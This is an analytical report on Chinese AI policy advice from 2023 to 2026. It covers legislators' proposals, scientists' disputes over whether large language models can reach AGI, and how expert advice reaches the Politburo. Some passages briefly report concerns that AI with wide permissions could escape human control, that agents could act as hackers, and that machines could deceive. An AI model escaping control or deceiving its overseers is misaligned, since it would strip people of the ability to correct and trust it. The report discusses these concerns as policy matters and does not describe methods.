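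The 2024 meetings also produced the clearest early reference to losing control of AI. Zhou Hongyi divided the risks of general AI into technical security, content security and "human security", which concerns how powerful strong AI might become and whether people could control it. Nancy Yu describes this as a warning of an existential threat, but the words she quotes are milder. Zhou asked for standards for testing large models and for safety functions to be built into the models instead of added on. That year, Lou Xiangping, a China Mobile manager, wanted AI service providers held accountable for mishaps, while the lawyer Zhang Yi asked for better regulation but warned that too many laws could hold the industry back, according to SCMP's *Two sessions 2024* (2024).

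In 2025 the best-documented request was for an AI law. Quan Heng, party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and several other NPC deputies wanted it to sort uses of AI into four groups: prohibited, high-risk, those that need transparency, and low-risk. Geopolitechs' *China’s AI Law* (2025) summarises the plan, which closely resembles the European Union's AI Act.

The 2026 requests were mostly about agents and cybersecurity. Zhou Hongyi proposed a "six forces" model of electricity, computing power, intelligence, talent, security and productivity, according to China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026). He also warned of "hacker agents". Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, said that AI with superhuman abilities and wide permissions could escape human control. Zong Qiang of China Telecom said that voice deepfakes were pushing the success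 rate of some frauds close to 100%. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published by AI Safety in China, reports that all three wanted more AI in cyber defence.

Liu no longer focused on AGI. In an interview with the *China Securities Journal* he asked the state to put AI into basic public health services, set up a national project on AI and rare diseases, and subsidise computing and software for one-person companies. Deng Zhonghan, a chip designer and CPPCC member, told the same newspaper that today's AI relies on statistical probability without really understanding the world, and asked whether it could ever take full responsibility for a critical task. His team is working on a processor that imitates human cognition. His views are close to Zhu's, but he wants AI to serve manufacturing and didn't ask for an AGI programme.

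The table lists the main requests. The organisations handling them must reply, so a proposer may have received an answer even where the entry is "none published".

| Year | Person | Body | Kind of request | What they asked for | Official reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Zhu Songchun | CPPCC | AGI programme | The priority of "two bombs, one satellite" | None published |
| 2023 | Liu Qingfeng | NPC | Commercial support | National computing and data platforms for large models | None published |
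| 2023 | Zhou Hongyi | CPPCC | Commercial support | Alliances of companies and institutes; open-source projects | None published |
| 2023 | Kou Gang | CPPCC | Commercial support and safety rules | A national computing network; red lines for generative AI | None published |
| 2024 | Liu Qingfeng | NPC | AGI programme | A national AGI development plan | None published |
| 2024 | Zhang Yunquan | CPPCC | Large-model programme | State-coordinated teams for a "sovereign" model | None published |
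| 2024 | Zhou Hongyi | CPPCC | Safety rules | Security standards for large models | None published |
| 2024 | Qi Xiangdong | CPPCC | Commercial support | Funds and cheap loans for AI security products | None published |
| 2024 | Fang Yan and others | NPC (bill) | Safety rules | An AI law to protect state secrets and prevent spying | The science ministry had a framework draft |
| 2025 | Quan Heng and others | NPC | Safety rules | An AI law with four levels of risk | No meaningful news in the committees' reports |
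| 2026 | Zhou Hongyi | CPPCC | Commercial support | Computing for AI in use, agent platforms, AI security | None published |
| 2026 | Liu Qingfeng | NPC | Commercial support | AI in public health; subsidies for small firms | None published |
| 2026 | Zong Qiang | NPC | Safety rules | Legislation on AI-enabled attacks and fraud | None published |

None of these requests would slow or limit work on AGI. The safety proposals deal with crime, secrets, standards and liability. Even Zhou and Qi, who mentioned losing control of AI, asked for better defences rather than red lines like those Yao and Zhang Yaqin endorsed.

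### What the proposers stood to gain

Most of the executives asked for things their own companies sell. In 2024, Zhou recommended that the government and state firms work with companies that have "AI + security" abilities, as his own company, 360, does. ChinaTalk's *Top 10 NPC Delegate Proposals* records that his other two proposals in 2023 were for more digital technology in small firms and better urban cybersecurity. According to Huanqiu, he told an industry meeting in April 2026 that the answer to dangerous agents was security agents, meaning models that police other models. Qi wanted the state to support AI security products as it had supported electric cars, with special funds and discounted loans.

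Liu's requests changed along with his business interests. In 2023 and 2024 iFlytek was trying to build a leading model on Chinese chips, and he asked for a national effort to do that. By 2026 he was promoting AI in schools, clinics and elderly care, all markets where iFlytek sells. His silence on AGI in that interview may reflect a new business strategy more than a new opinion about whether AGI is possible.

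Zhu's motives are harder to judge. A national AGI programme would very likely have brought money to BIGAI, since few Chinese institutes had AGI in their name or had worked on it for as long. The brochure also promotes half a dozen related companies. One has raised over 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) and sells computing services, although Zhu argues that computing power isn't decisive. Another is designing a special chip for AGI. It is unclear whether Zhu owns shares in any of them. But he criticised data-driven AI when it was fashionable and profitable, and someone interested mainly in money would probably have started a language-model company.

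Warning about a danger helps sell protection against it, so requests from people with a commercial interest are poor evidence of how worried they are. The requests could still be right. Cybersecurity firms see attacks before most people do, and their warnings about AI hackers have held up well.

### What reached policy

The 2026–2030 plan, published at the 2026 meetings, calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, this is the first use of the term in a major national policy document since the Politburo briefly mentioned it in 2023. The 2023 mention came at the Politburo's regular April meeting on the economy, about eight weeks after Zhu's proposal, not at a study session as the newsletter reports.

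That timing is suggestive, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both events. It had prompted Zhu to say that AGI seemed within reach, and it may have had the same effect on the officials who draft Politburo documents. The state had also been funding similar work for years. BIGAI was founded in 2020, and a draft guide to the national AI research programme, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022), invited research on the theory of "more general" AI six months before ChatGPT appeared. So Zhu was proposing a large expansion of work the state already funded.

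Zhu doesn't seem to have got the priority he wanted for general AI. The premier's report to the 2024 meetings launched "AI+", a campaign to spread AI through the economy, but did not specifically mention AGI or basic AI research, according to AI Safety in China. Liu's national AGI plan has not appeared either. The 2026 plan's "exploring pathways" is far from the priority of a nuclear programme, and most of its AI content is about chips, data and industrial use.

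The word "pathways" fits Zhu's argument that there is more than one route, though the drafters could have taken the idea from him or from other scientists who had made the same case. By 2021 some in Beijing were proposing to supplement large models with agents that learn from their surroundings, and Wuhan is now testing a version of this, according to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*.

Kou's proposal for a national computing network has been more successful, since the 2026 plan includes coordinating computing power across the country. But this work, too, began before he proposed it, as the government had approved its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" hubs by early 2022. Zhou called for agents in 2026 in the same week that the premier, in his report, told officials to speed up their adoption, so neither is likely to have caused the other.

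The proposals for an AI law are the best documented. Changhao (2025), in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2024 Legislative Proposals*, reports that when Fang Yan and other deputies submitted their bill in 2024, the NPC's education and science committee disclosed that the science ministry was leading the work and had a "framework draft". The law was already in the legislature's plans, so the bill led the committee to disclose work that had already begun. In 2025 the State Council dropped the draft law from its yearly plan and promised more vaguely to advance legislation for AI's healthy development. According to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, the committees' reports on that year's bills added nothing meaningful.

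On AI emergencies, the advisers followed the leaders. Xi asked for risk warnings and emergency response at the Politburo session in April 2025, and the new five-year plan repeated his wording in March 2026. That same month Miao Wei, a former industry minister on the CPPCC's Standing Committee, called in *People's Daily* for a system to manage AI emergencies. Miao added regular drills and a scheme for testing AI products under supervision before their full release.

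Requests about losing control of AI may be the least likely to succeed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators were still mainly concerned with information security and AI-generated content. It judged that proposals based on loss of control were unlikely to make much progress with them, while cooperation against people who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. That would suit the security companies, which have been asking for help against hackers since 2023.

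## Do large language models lead to general AI? Where the advisers disagree

Zhu Songchun wants China to build AGI on a new design because he thinks large language models can't reach it. Gao Wen wrote in 2025 that large models would remain the main direction for the foreseeable future. The technical question between them is whether engineers can reach AGI by training ever larger models with more data and computing power, plus reinforcement learning, or need a different kind of machine.

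It is hard to find an adviser who says that scaling alone will be enough to reach general AI, and most critics of language models want to add something to them rather than abandon them.

| Scientist | Role of large models | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao Wen | The main road | Chips and computing power |
| Zheng Nanning | The planner in a larger system | Physical experience, causal reasoning |
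| Zhang Yaqin | One part of a combined system | Efficiency, a grasp of the physical world |
| Huang Tiejun | One of three paths to combine | Live input from the senses, brain-inspired design |
| Mu-ming Poo | A feasible starting point | A body, learning rules closer to the brain's |
| Xu Zongben | Powerful but poorly understood | Mathematical theory |
| Zeng Yi | Not the foundation | The structure of the brain |
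| Zhu Songchun | A dead end | Values and a cognitive architecture |

Poo is a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a leading figure in the country's brain research. Xu is a mathematician at Xi'an Jiaotong University, where Zheng also works. Xu won China's highest award in AI, according to XJTU (2025). Neither Poo nor Xu is known to have lectured the Politburo.

### A study of the critics

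The fullest survey of these doubts is CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025). Hannas, Chang and colleagues read public statements by senior scientists, then checked whether Chinese research papers showed the same concerns. They searched for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both general AI and language models, and found about 35 in CSET's own database and another 43 on the web. They dropped 15 as off topic, reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 that dealt with weaknesses of language models.

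They found strong scepticism that language models alone could lead to general AI. The complaints included poor reasoning, false statements, high running costs and the lack of a body. Several scientists who had criticised language models in public, including Zhang, Zeng and Zhu, had also written papers on the list.

The study is a good catalogue of objections but can't show how common they are, because the researchers picked the 24 papers for dealing with weaknesses and didn't count optimistic papers. Researchers who try to fix a weakness also haven't necessarily given up on the approach. For example, one of the 24 is a 2021 paper about controlling what a language model writes. Its authors include Tang Jie, who founded the language-model company Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

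Hannas and colleagues themselves saw no theoretical basis for expecting reasoning to emerge from predicting the next word. They thought newer techniques, such as having a model work through a problem in steps, improved the results without solving the underlying problem. This view was defensible in January 2025 but is much harder to defend now.

### Reasoning about causes

The objection about causes starts from how these models learn. Text about umbrellas often mentions wet streets, so a model that has seen the word "umbrella" will expect rain. But opening an umbrella doesn't make a street wet. Statisticians write the difference as

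P(wet street | umbrella) ≠ P(wet street | do(umbrella))

where "do" means that someone opens the umbrella on purpose, whatever the weather. A system that knows only the left side can predict but can't plan, because planning requires knowing what an action will change. Zheng Nanning makes a version of this argument. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, adds that language models are weak at logic and don't know when or why they are wrong.

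Results in mathematics have largely answered the complaint about logic. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described the proofs on his blog that month. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. In July 2025 the reporter Gao Yang (郜, 2025) quoted a Cambridge mathematician at the World AI Conference who said that AI could write beautiful steps of a proof but couldn't propose a theory as grand as the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures linking distant parts of mathematics. The claim about grand theories is harder to judge, because solving a famous problem is different from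 deciding which problems a field should have.

But a proof is pure deduction, so producing one is weak evidence that a model understands cause and effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test because players get no instructions and have to work out the rules of small game-like worlds by acting and watching what changes. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and the best models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Scores like these are hard to explain if the models know only which things occur together. But the worlds are small, their rules are fixed, and players can restart after a bad move, which a doctor or a finance minister can't do.

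The research group METR measures the length of the tasks a model can finish by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In November 2026 it reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the figure was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach a working month of 170 hours in under ten months. Zheng Qinghua could still be right that models don't know when they are wrong, because these are mostly software tasks with answers that someone can check, and the success rate is only one half. His objection is therefore still a reason to doubt that language models are reliable, but no longer a good argument that they can't reason.

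### Learning without a body

Huang Tiejun calls what large models do "static emergence" because they acquire abilities from a fixed collection of data, whereas an animal gains new ones by acting on its surroundings. In *Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence* (2023), Xu Bo, who heads the academy's Institute of Automation, and Poo expected models joined to robots to learn in this second way. But they saw a body as the next step for language models rather than a replacement for them, and wrote that these models "point to a feasible approach for developing AGI", with no known upper limit on their ability.

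Yuan Yulin, a linguist in Macau, makes the best case that a body isn't necessary. In *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* (袁, 2025), he compares a language model to a prisoner in Plato's cave, who sees only shadows but can work out a lot about what casts them. His examples are the words "table" and "hungry". People write about putting things on tables, sitting at them and bumping into them, and about what hungry people feel and do. A model that learns these patterns has an approximate picture of tables and hunger, although it has never touched a table or felt hungry. He concludes that language models can still lead to general AI.

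The results so far favour Yuan on intellectual work, because models without bodies have done advanced mathematics and long programming jobs. Those results don't extend to physical work. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) reports from a robot conference in Beijing that data from the physical world is scarce and the models are still small. One of the experts, Zhang Jianzhong, runs a company that sells AI chips and so gains if robots need bigger models. But the shortage of data is real, because no collection of recordings of physical tasks, such as folding laundry, is comparable in size to the internet.

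Whether the objection holds therefore depends on what AGI means. If AGI means the ability to do most intellectual tasks, a body seems helpful but probably not essential. Zheng Nanning's definition requires a machine to perceive the world as people do, and language models still fall well short of that.

### Twenty watts

Notes published by Zhang Yaqin's institute when ChatGPT was new put AGI ten or even twenty years away. They compared the human brain, which runs about 86 billion neurons on about 20 watts, with large models that activate most of their network for every word. This inefficiency meant that heavy use could even increase a company's losses. As a remedy, the notes proposed "sparse" models, in which only the relevant parts switch on, as in the brain.

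Training a language model still takes far more energy than a brain uses while growing up. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Researchers at Google estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, a small model by today's standards, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, nearly 370 times as much. But a company can train a model once and copy it for millions of users, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

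The comparison is different for a single answer. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in September 2026 that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test had fallen from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. If electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and the seller at least covers its power bill, each answer uses no more than 4 watt-hours. An expert's brain uses 10 watt-hours in half an hour of thinking about the question. This rough calculation suggests that the brain no longer has an energy advantage for some kinds of work.

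Energy was always a weak argument against AGI, since a machine that uses a lot of energy can still be intelligent. A more interesting objection is that the brain learns from much less data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, and GPT-3 trained on 3,000 times as many. Developers may also lack the right kinds of data. *Alibaba Cloud founder* (Liang, 2026) reports that Wang Jian, an academician who founded Alibaba's cloud business, thinks the next generation of models needs scientific data. None of the 2026 results described above shows a model learning from as little data as a child does, so this part of the objection still stands.

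### Xu Zongben and the missing mathematics

Song and Chen report that Xu Zongben said at the World AI Conference in July 2025 that large models were still confined to finite-dimensional techniques and could hardly touch the essence of intelligence. He wanted researchers to judge AI by "limit theory", the mathematics of what a process approaches as it continues forever. He also said that China needed its own basic theory of AI, and people to work on it, to have a leading voice in the field. The mathematician Shing-Tung Yau has similarly complained that nobody has systematically established AI's mathematical foundations, according to the Beijing mathematics institute BIMSA.

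Nine months later Xu and three colleagues published a theory of this kind, *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). They treat a model's performance as a function of the amount of data *N* and the numbers of parameters *P* and training steps *K*. They compare intelligence to the square root of two. The fractions 1.4, 1.41 and 1.414 get closer to it, but no fraction equals it. Similarly, they argue, the abilities of large models belong to an infinitely deep network that real models only approximate.

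Such a limit doesn't always exist. Suppose each layer of a network could stretch the difference between two inputs by 10%. After 100 layers a tiny difference could be nearly 14,000 times as large, and the output would be useless. The theory therefore requires that, beyond a certain depth, no layer enlarges differences and the layers settle down to doing almost the same thing. If these conditions hold, the remaining error shrinks roughly as

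*N*<sup>−1/2</sup> + *P*<sup>−1/2</sup> + *β*<sup>*K*</sup>

with *β* between 0 and 1. Four times as many parameters would then halve the part of the error that comes from the model's size.

Shu and colleagues checked the second condition on five open models with up to 80 layers. They took a model's internal state partway through its work, fed it separately into every layer and measured how much each layer changed it. Most later layers barely changed states taken from deep in the network, as the theory predicts. The test is fairly weak, though, because each layer in these models adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so the small changes are partly due to the design. The theory doesn't yet properly cover this design, which they leave for later work. Measured error has also usually fallen more slowly than the formula implies. In a 2022 DeepMind study, halving the part of the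 error due to model size took about eight times as many parameters.

Even if the theory is right, it shows only that performance approaches a limit, which could be above or below human ability. Engineers have made progress without the theory, much as people built steam engines before they understood thermodynamics. The missing mathematics matters more for safety because, as Andrew Yao complains, nobody can yet prove how a large model will behave.

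### Who has changed their mind

Xu has come closest. In 2025 he treated finite size as a barrier between large models and real intelligence. The 2026 paper concludes that finite models can approximate the infinite system effectively, and its introduction describes them as "paving a promising path toward general artificial intelligence". This is considerably softer than his 2025 position, but Xu is one of four authors and hasn't announced a change of view.

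Poo has been more consistent. In Liberation Daily's *Mu-ming Poo*, an interview after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he said that R1, unlike the algorithms behind deep learning, was not an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1". He called it progress "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed, and thought such progress could matter more than an original breakthrough. Yao disagreed about the label and wrote that May, in an article carried by Huanqiu (环球网), that DeepSeek did fit the definition of "0 to 1" innovation. Poo also predicted that language models and brain-inspired AI would merge within five years. He had an interest in saying so, since officials were then drafting the next five-year plan for China's brain research and the interviewer had asked whether anyone still needed to study the brain.

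There are some signs of this merger. *Neuromorphic spike-based large language model* (2025) describes a language model built from artificial neurons that signal only when something happens, which saves energy. In a talk abstract, Poo lists other ideas engineers could borrow from the brain, such as more varied neurons and ways to store and erase memories. He also writes of AI "approaching" human-level intelligence.

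Others haven't publicly changed their minds. Zhu told the same Shanghai conference in July 2026 that China shouldn't let "Musk faith" lead it astray, according to a headline from Tencent's technology news service. That month, 21st Century Business Herald reported that Li Guojie, an academician who once ran Sun Ninghui's institute, thinks the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is unlikely to produce real AGI by itself. Zhu, Li and Zheng Nanning, in his Pudong lecture, all spoke before the proofs and test scores of November. Their silence since then is weak evidence that those results didn't change their views.

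### Why a chip shortage favours other routes

A little arithmetic shows how unlikely a cheaper route can be and still be the better bet for a country short of chips. Let *s* be the chance that scaling leads to AGI for someone with enough chips, *q* the chance that China gets enough chips in time, and *a* the chance that a cheaper design works. If the two programmes cost the same, China does better with the cheaper design when

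*a* > *qs*

Suppose scaling has a 50% chance of leading to general AI and the alternative has only a 10% chance. If China has a 15% chance of getting the chips that scaling needs, scaling gives it a 7.5% chance of success, so the alternative is the better bet. An American company with all the chips it wants would choose scaling, given the same 50% and 10% odds.

Some supporters make the connection openly. Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentary, presents a redesign of machine cognition as China's answer to American chip restrictions. It praises the design from Zhu's institute and a start-up incubator that the institute helped to found. It also claims that leading researchers everywhere are quietly abandoning scaling, but events in the rest of 2026 didn't support that claim. CSET similarly concluded from DeepSeek that better algorithms might give China other routes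 to AGI. But rivals can copy a better algorithm, and those with more chips may then gain more from it.

The government hasn't had to choose between large models and other approaches. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, describes city policies that fund both. Beijing's 2023 measures included embodied and brain-inspired systems, and Shanghai's 2025 programme added spatial, scientific and group intelligence. Officials may also like some of these alternatives for political reasons. Hannas and colleagues suggest that Zhu's plan to build values into a machine appeals to leaders who fear that the output of large models will escape censorship.

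The chip shortage probably explains the funding better than it explains the scientists' beliefs. Zhu founded his institute in 2020, two years before Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Western critics with no shortage of chips, such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, have raised many of the same objections. Not all the Chinese sceptics think a new design would make chips less important, either. Li Guojie doubts that Transformers are enough, but he also calls for a complete Chinese computing system, from chips to software.

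## How scientific advice reaches the central leadership

A scientist who thinks that language models are a dead end, or that AGI could escape human control, can't simply say so in a lecture to the Politburo. Officials choose the subject of each lecture, usually months ahead, approve the lecturer and check the text. Scientists can more easily express an unusual opinion in an academy report, a confidential memo or a small meeting, though the leaders may never see the report or raise the subject.

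Most of what outsiders know about how lectures are prepared dates from the years when Hu Jintao led the party, 2002 to 2012. In 2007 the magazine *Xiaokang* interviewed former lecturers and staff of the party's General Office, which organises the leadership's meetings and handles its documents. Tanaka Osamu (2007), a Japanese specialist on China, summarised the article in *党中央政治局集団学習会の内幕*. Lu (2007) also relied on it in *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, so the two accounts are not independent. A 2014 article on Xinhua's website, which Tanaka also summarised, describes nearly the same procedure under Xi. There is no comparable account of how Gao Wen, Zheng Nanning or Yu Xiaohui prepared.

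### From subject to script

The Central Policy Research Office, which also drafts speeches and documents for the party leadership, selects the subject of each Politburo study session. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) reports that Politburo members can propose subjects from the policy areas they supervise, and that the General Office, party commissions and major policy institutions can submit others. The general secretary presumably approves the final choice. *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (Hart, 2021) notes that Xi also chairs many of the commissions, so he can shape the proposals as well as veto them.

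Preparing a lecture usually takes three or four months, though the reporters Wu, Jiang and Li (2011) give a range of three to six in *Where 'top student' has a new meaning*. If officials kept to the usual schedule for Zheng's lecture of 25 April 2025, they settled on AI by 25 January at the latest. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, so on that schedule the lecture could have been a response to R1, as is commonly guessed, only if officials chose the topic within days of the release.

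Officials can move faster in an emergency. In April 2003, during the SARS epidemic, the Politburo heard three lecturers instead of the usual two. Tanaka thinks officials added the epidemic to a session on science and technology that they had already planned. One of the three lecturers was Xue Lan, who later chaired the AI governance committee.

Accounts differ on who picks the lecturer. Lu writes that the ministry responsible for the subject assembles a research team and chooses the lecturers and main writers, whom the General Office must approve. Zhang Baijia, a party historian who lectured in 2008, told Wu and colleagues that the General Office sends the subject to an institution, which nominates someone. Huang Renwei of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences said that a ministry asks several experts for outlines and picks the best. All three accounts may be accurate for different sessions.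 Under each arrangement, officials can get the lecture they want by choosing the right scientist, without editing the text.

A team drafts the lecture, and the lecturer may not write any of it. Sometimes two teams compete, which also gives the organisers a backup. According to Tanaka's summary, team members revise the draft until none of them objects, so each has a veto. If eight people each have an 80% chance of accepting a bold claim, and they judge independently, all eight will accept it only 17% of the time (0.8<sup>8</sup>). Colleagues influence one another, so the real odds may be better, but requiring unanimity still favours uncontroversial claims. The advisers' disagreements over language models would be hard to include except as a statement that experts disagree.

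The General Office and the Policy Research Office then check the text. Zhang said his notes needed at least three or four drafts. The team holds two or three full rehearsals, where officials from both offices and the ministry comment on everything, including the speaker's volume and pace. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations, took four months and several mock seminars to prepare a 45-minute lecture in 2004.

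Jia Kang, an economist who lectured on tax reform in 2010, said, "we cannot lecture on points other than those written on the notes." Zhang said the final draft largely reflected group discussion rather than the speaker's own opinion. He thought scientists and economists had more freedom than people who lectured about the party, but Jia's experience suggests that economists still had little.

The energy researcher Zhou Dadi, who lectured in 2005, said that when experts disagree, lecturers should tell the leaders about the conflicting views and say which is mainstream. Lecturers may give their own opinion but can't argue for it without presenting the others. If this rule still held in 2025, Zheng couldn't have built a lecture around the claim that AGI would arrive within five years, or that it would probably end in disaster. But the rule would have encouraged him to report that some respected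 scientists believe these things. The Politburo may therefore have heard the most alarming views about AI as minority opinions.

### Two hours in Huairen Hall

The sessions normally take place in Huairen Hall, inside the Zhongnanhai leadership compound in Beijing. The general secretary sits at an oval table opposite the lecturer, with the other Politburo members and senior officials along the sides. Zhou Dadi said he had to keep his lecture simple because his audience would also include ministers and provincial governors. Officials from outside the Politburo listen but don't join the discussion.

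Under Hu, two lecturers spoke for 40 minutes each, the members had 30 minutes for questions and discussion, and Hu closed with ten minutes of remarks. Wu and colleagues instead give 45 minutes for each speaker and 20 for discussion. Both versions add up to about two hours.

The questions are the least scripted part of a session. Hu was the first to question Qin, asking about financial security, and later discussed the subject with him alone. When Zhang and his fellow lecturer said that reform was getting harder, some leaders disagreed because they thought it had been harder at the start. A session on the history of Chinese socialism in December 2004 lasted more than three hours because the discussion alone took over an hour. A thirty-minute discussion, shared equally, would give each of the 24 members 75 seconds. A lecturer on AI could speak more freely about losing control of the technology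 in the discussion than in the lecture, but only if a member raised the subject.

Xi usually invites one lecturer, and Xi himself speaks for longer than Hu did. Gore estimates from the published text that Xi's speech at a November 2015 session on Marxist economics took nearly half an hour to read aloud. The published version may be longer than the one he delivered, but 4,300 Chinese characters of policy is too much to improvise after a lecture, so his staff must have written most of it beforehand.

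Xi's words as Xinhua reports them are therefore poor evidence of how he reacted to the lecturer that afternoon. But an adviser's ideas could have reached the speech earlier. The Policy Research Office reviews the lecture and also helps write for the general secretary, so its staff could copy an idea from the lecture into the speech. They could just as easily ask the lecturer to cover points Xi already planned to make, so agreement between a lecture and Xi's speech doesn't show whose idea came first.

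Xinhua summarises Xi's speech within a day or so, and the party sometimes publishes a fuller text later, as it did with the 2015 speech almost five years afterwards. In December 2026 Xinhua announced a new volume of official documents that includes his speeches to two sessions in mid-2024, on employment and party discipline. Officials study the speeches and cite them. Hart gives the example of 2021 rules on blockchain that refer to Xi's remarks at a 2019 session on the technology. Lower-ranking officials therefore learn about AI from Xi's speech rather than from the scientist's lecture, which is not made public.

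### Counting sessions and lecturers

The Politburo held 77 study sessions under Hu and 43 in Xi's first term. It had held at least 40 in his second term by July 2022, when Chongqing Technology and Business University's party organisation department (重庆工商大学党委组织部, 2022) included the 40th in its monthly study pack, *2022年7月组织生活学习资料汇编*. Another 27 by the end of July 2026 bring the total to at least 187, of which only two are known to have been on AI itself.

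Science and technology have nevertheless become more common subjects. Gore counts three such sessions out of 77 under Hu, and six out of 67 under Xi up to October 2020. The topics have also become more specific. Hart notes that the Politburo studied broad science strategy under Hu, while under Xi it has studied big data, AI, blockchain and quantum technology. Economics sessions fell from 18 under Hu to nine in Xi's first 74, by Hart's count. Gore's figures are lower because he sorts the subjects differently, but they show the same decline.

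The evidence that Xi prefers officials to scholars is less straightforward. Gore writes that 88 scholars gave all the lectures in Hu's first term, while Xi invited 35 non-scholars in his own first term. In April 2017, for example, the governor of the central bank and the heads of the banking and securities regulators spoke on financial security. At other sessions, members studied by themselves or visited a site, such as Beijing's technology district.

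Gore overstates the real contrast with Hu. Lu counts 87 lecturers between December 2002 and August 2007. Only 29 came from universities, and over half came from research institutes of the government, party or army. Li Wufeng, who lectured on the internet in January 2007, worked for the party's internet publicity bureau. The other lecturer that day, Cao Shumin, came from the telecoms research academy that later became CAICT, Yu Xiaohui's institute.

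Xi's second and third terms look different from his first. People's Daily Online lists the posts of the 20 people who lectured between February 2023 and April 2026. Eight worked at universities, if the head of a university-based energy laboratory counts. Nine came from research institutes or schools of the party, state or army, and three were serving officials or officers. Xinhua's report on the July 2026 session adds a fourth serving official or officer, from the Central Military Commission. About 40% of lecturers therefore now come from universities, compared with a third in Hu's first term. The number of scholars has fallen mainly because Xi invites one lecturer per session, while Hu invited two.

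Xi has continued to rely on academicians for technical subjects. The lecturers on big data, AI, blockchain and quantum technology between 2017 and 2020 were all academicians who worked at universities, as is Zheng. Yu is an exception, perhaps because future industries concern economic planners as much as scientists. Zheng was 72 when he spoke, while most lecturers in the Hu years were between 45 and 55. A very senior scientist risks less by raising an awkward point, but he may also be further from the laboratories that build the newest models.

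In November 2019, Xue Lan lectured the full Politburo for the second time, this time on managing emergencies. He had been chairing the AI governance committee for eight months. Neither lecture was about AI, but the organisers evidently trusted him, and a leader who wanted his opinion on AI could easily have asked for it. He now calls loss of control the most worrying risk from AI.

### Routes outside the lecture hall

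Lu says senior officials can talk to an expert alone at any time, or invite several to a workshop. They also receive a lot of written advice. The table compares the main channels. The last column is a judgement of each procedure, because the advice itself is mostly secret.

| Channel | Who sets the question | Who edits the answer | Who reads or hears it | What becomes public | Room for an unusual view of AGI |
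| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politburo lecture | Policy Research Office and general secretary | Drafting team, ministry, two party offices | Politburo and invited officials | Subject, lecturer's name, Xi's speech | Little, except as a minority view |
| Academy project | The academy, often with a government body | Project team and academy reviewers | The bodies that asked for it, sometimes leaders | Often a journal article | Considerable |
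| Internal report | The author, an editor or an official | Editors and leaders' staff | From a few leaders to many officials | Almost nothing | Considerable, if it gets through |
| AI Strategic Advisory Committee | Science ministry | Members and the ministry | Officials who carry out the AI plan | Membership and a few events | Some |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | The commission and its office | Its advisers and the science ministry | Party leaders responsible for science | Very little | Unknown |
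| Ministry institute | Its ministry | Institute managers and the ministry | Ministry officials | Yearly reports and white papers | Little, unless the ministry asks |
| Expert symposium | The leader who calls it | The speaker and the leader's staff | That leader and other officials present | Speakers' names and the leader's speech | Some |

#### Academy projects

The two national academies have a formal duty to advise the state. A government body can request a study, or academicians can propose one for the academy to fund. A team then works on the study for a year or more and sends its conclusions to the government, sometimes with a short set of recommendations for leaders.

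This channel has already carried a warning about AGI. The 2021 paper that Gao Wen signed came out of an academy project, and the academy's journal printed its prediction of catastrophe, which a drafting team for the Politburo might well have cut.

However, the published paper may differ from the report the government received. A team can put speculative material in a journal and give officials a short list of practical requests, or it can be blunter in private. The process is also slow: the project's number dates it to 2019, and the paper came out in 2021. An AI report that takes two years may describe models nobody uses any more, though this matters less for a general warning about AGI than for advice about particular systems.

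#### Internal reports and leaders' instructions

Chinese officials read many bulletins, called *neican* ("internal reference"), that the public never sees. Xinhua, party newspapers, ministries, academies and universities produce them. Some go to thousands of officials, while the most restricted go only to the top leaders and a few others. The articles are usually short. An expert can write one, or a journalist can interview experts and write it for them.

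A leader who finds a report important may write an instruction on it, known as a *pishi*, and send it to a ministry. The leader may ask the ministry to study the problem, or tell it to act and report back. Even a few words can make a subject an official's top priority. A leader who only circles his own name has acknowledged the document without giving an opinion.

Of the written channels, this one gives an unusual belief the best chance of reaching a leader intact. A single author can make one argument without also presenting the mainstream view. Zeng Yi, for example, could explain his fear of deceptive machines in two pages. Because the channel is secret, a leader can also take a strange idea seriously without embarrassment.

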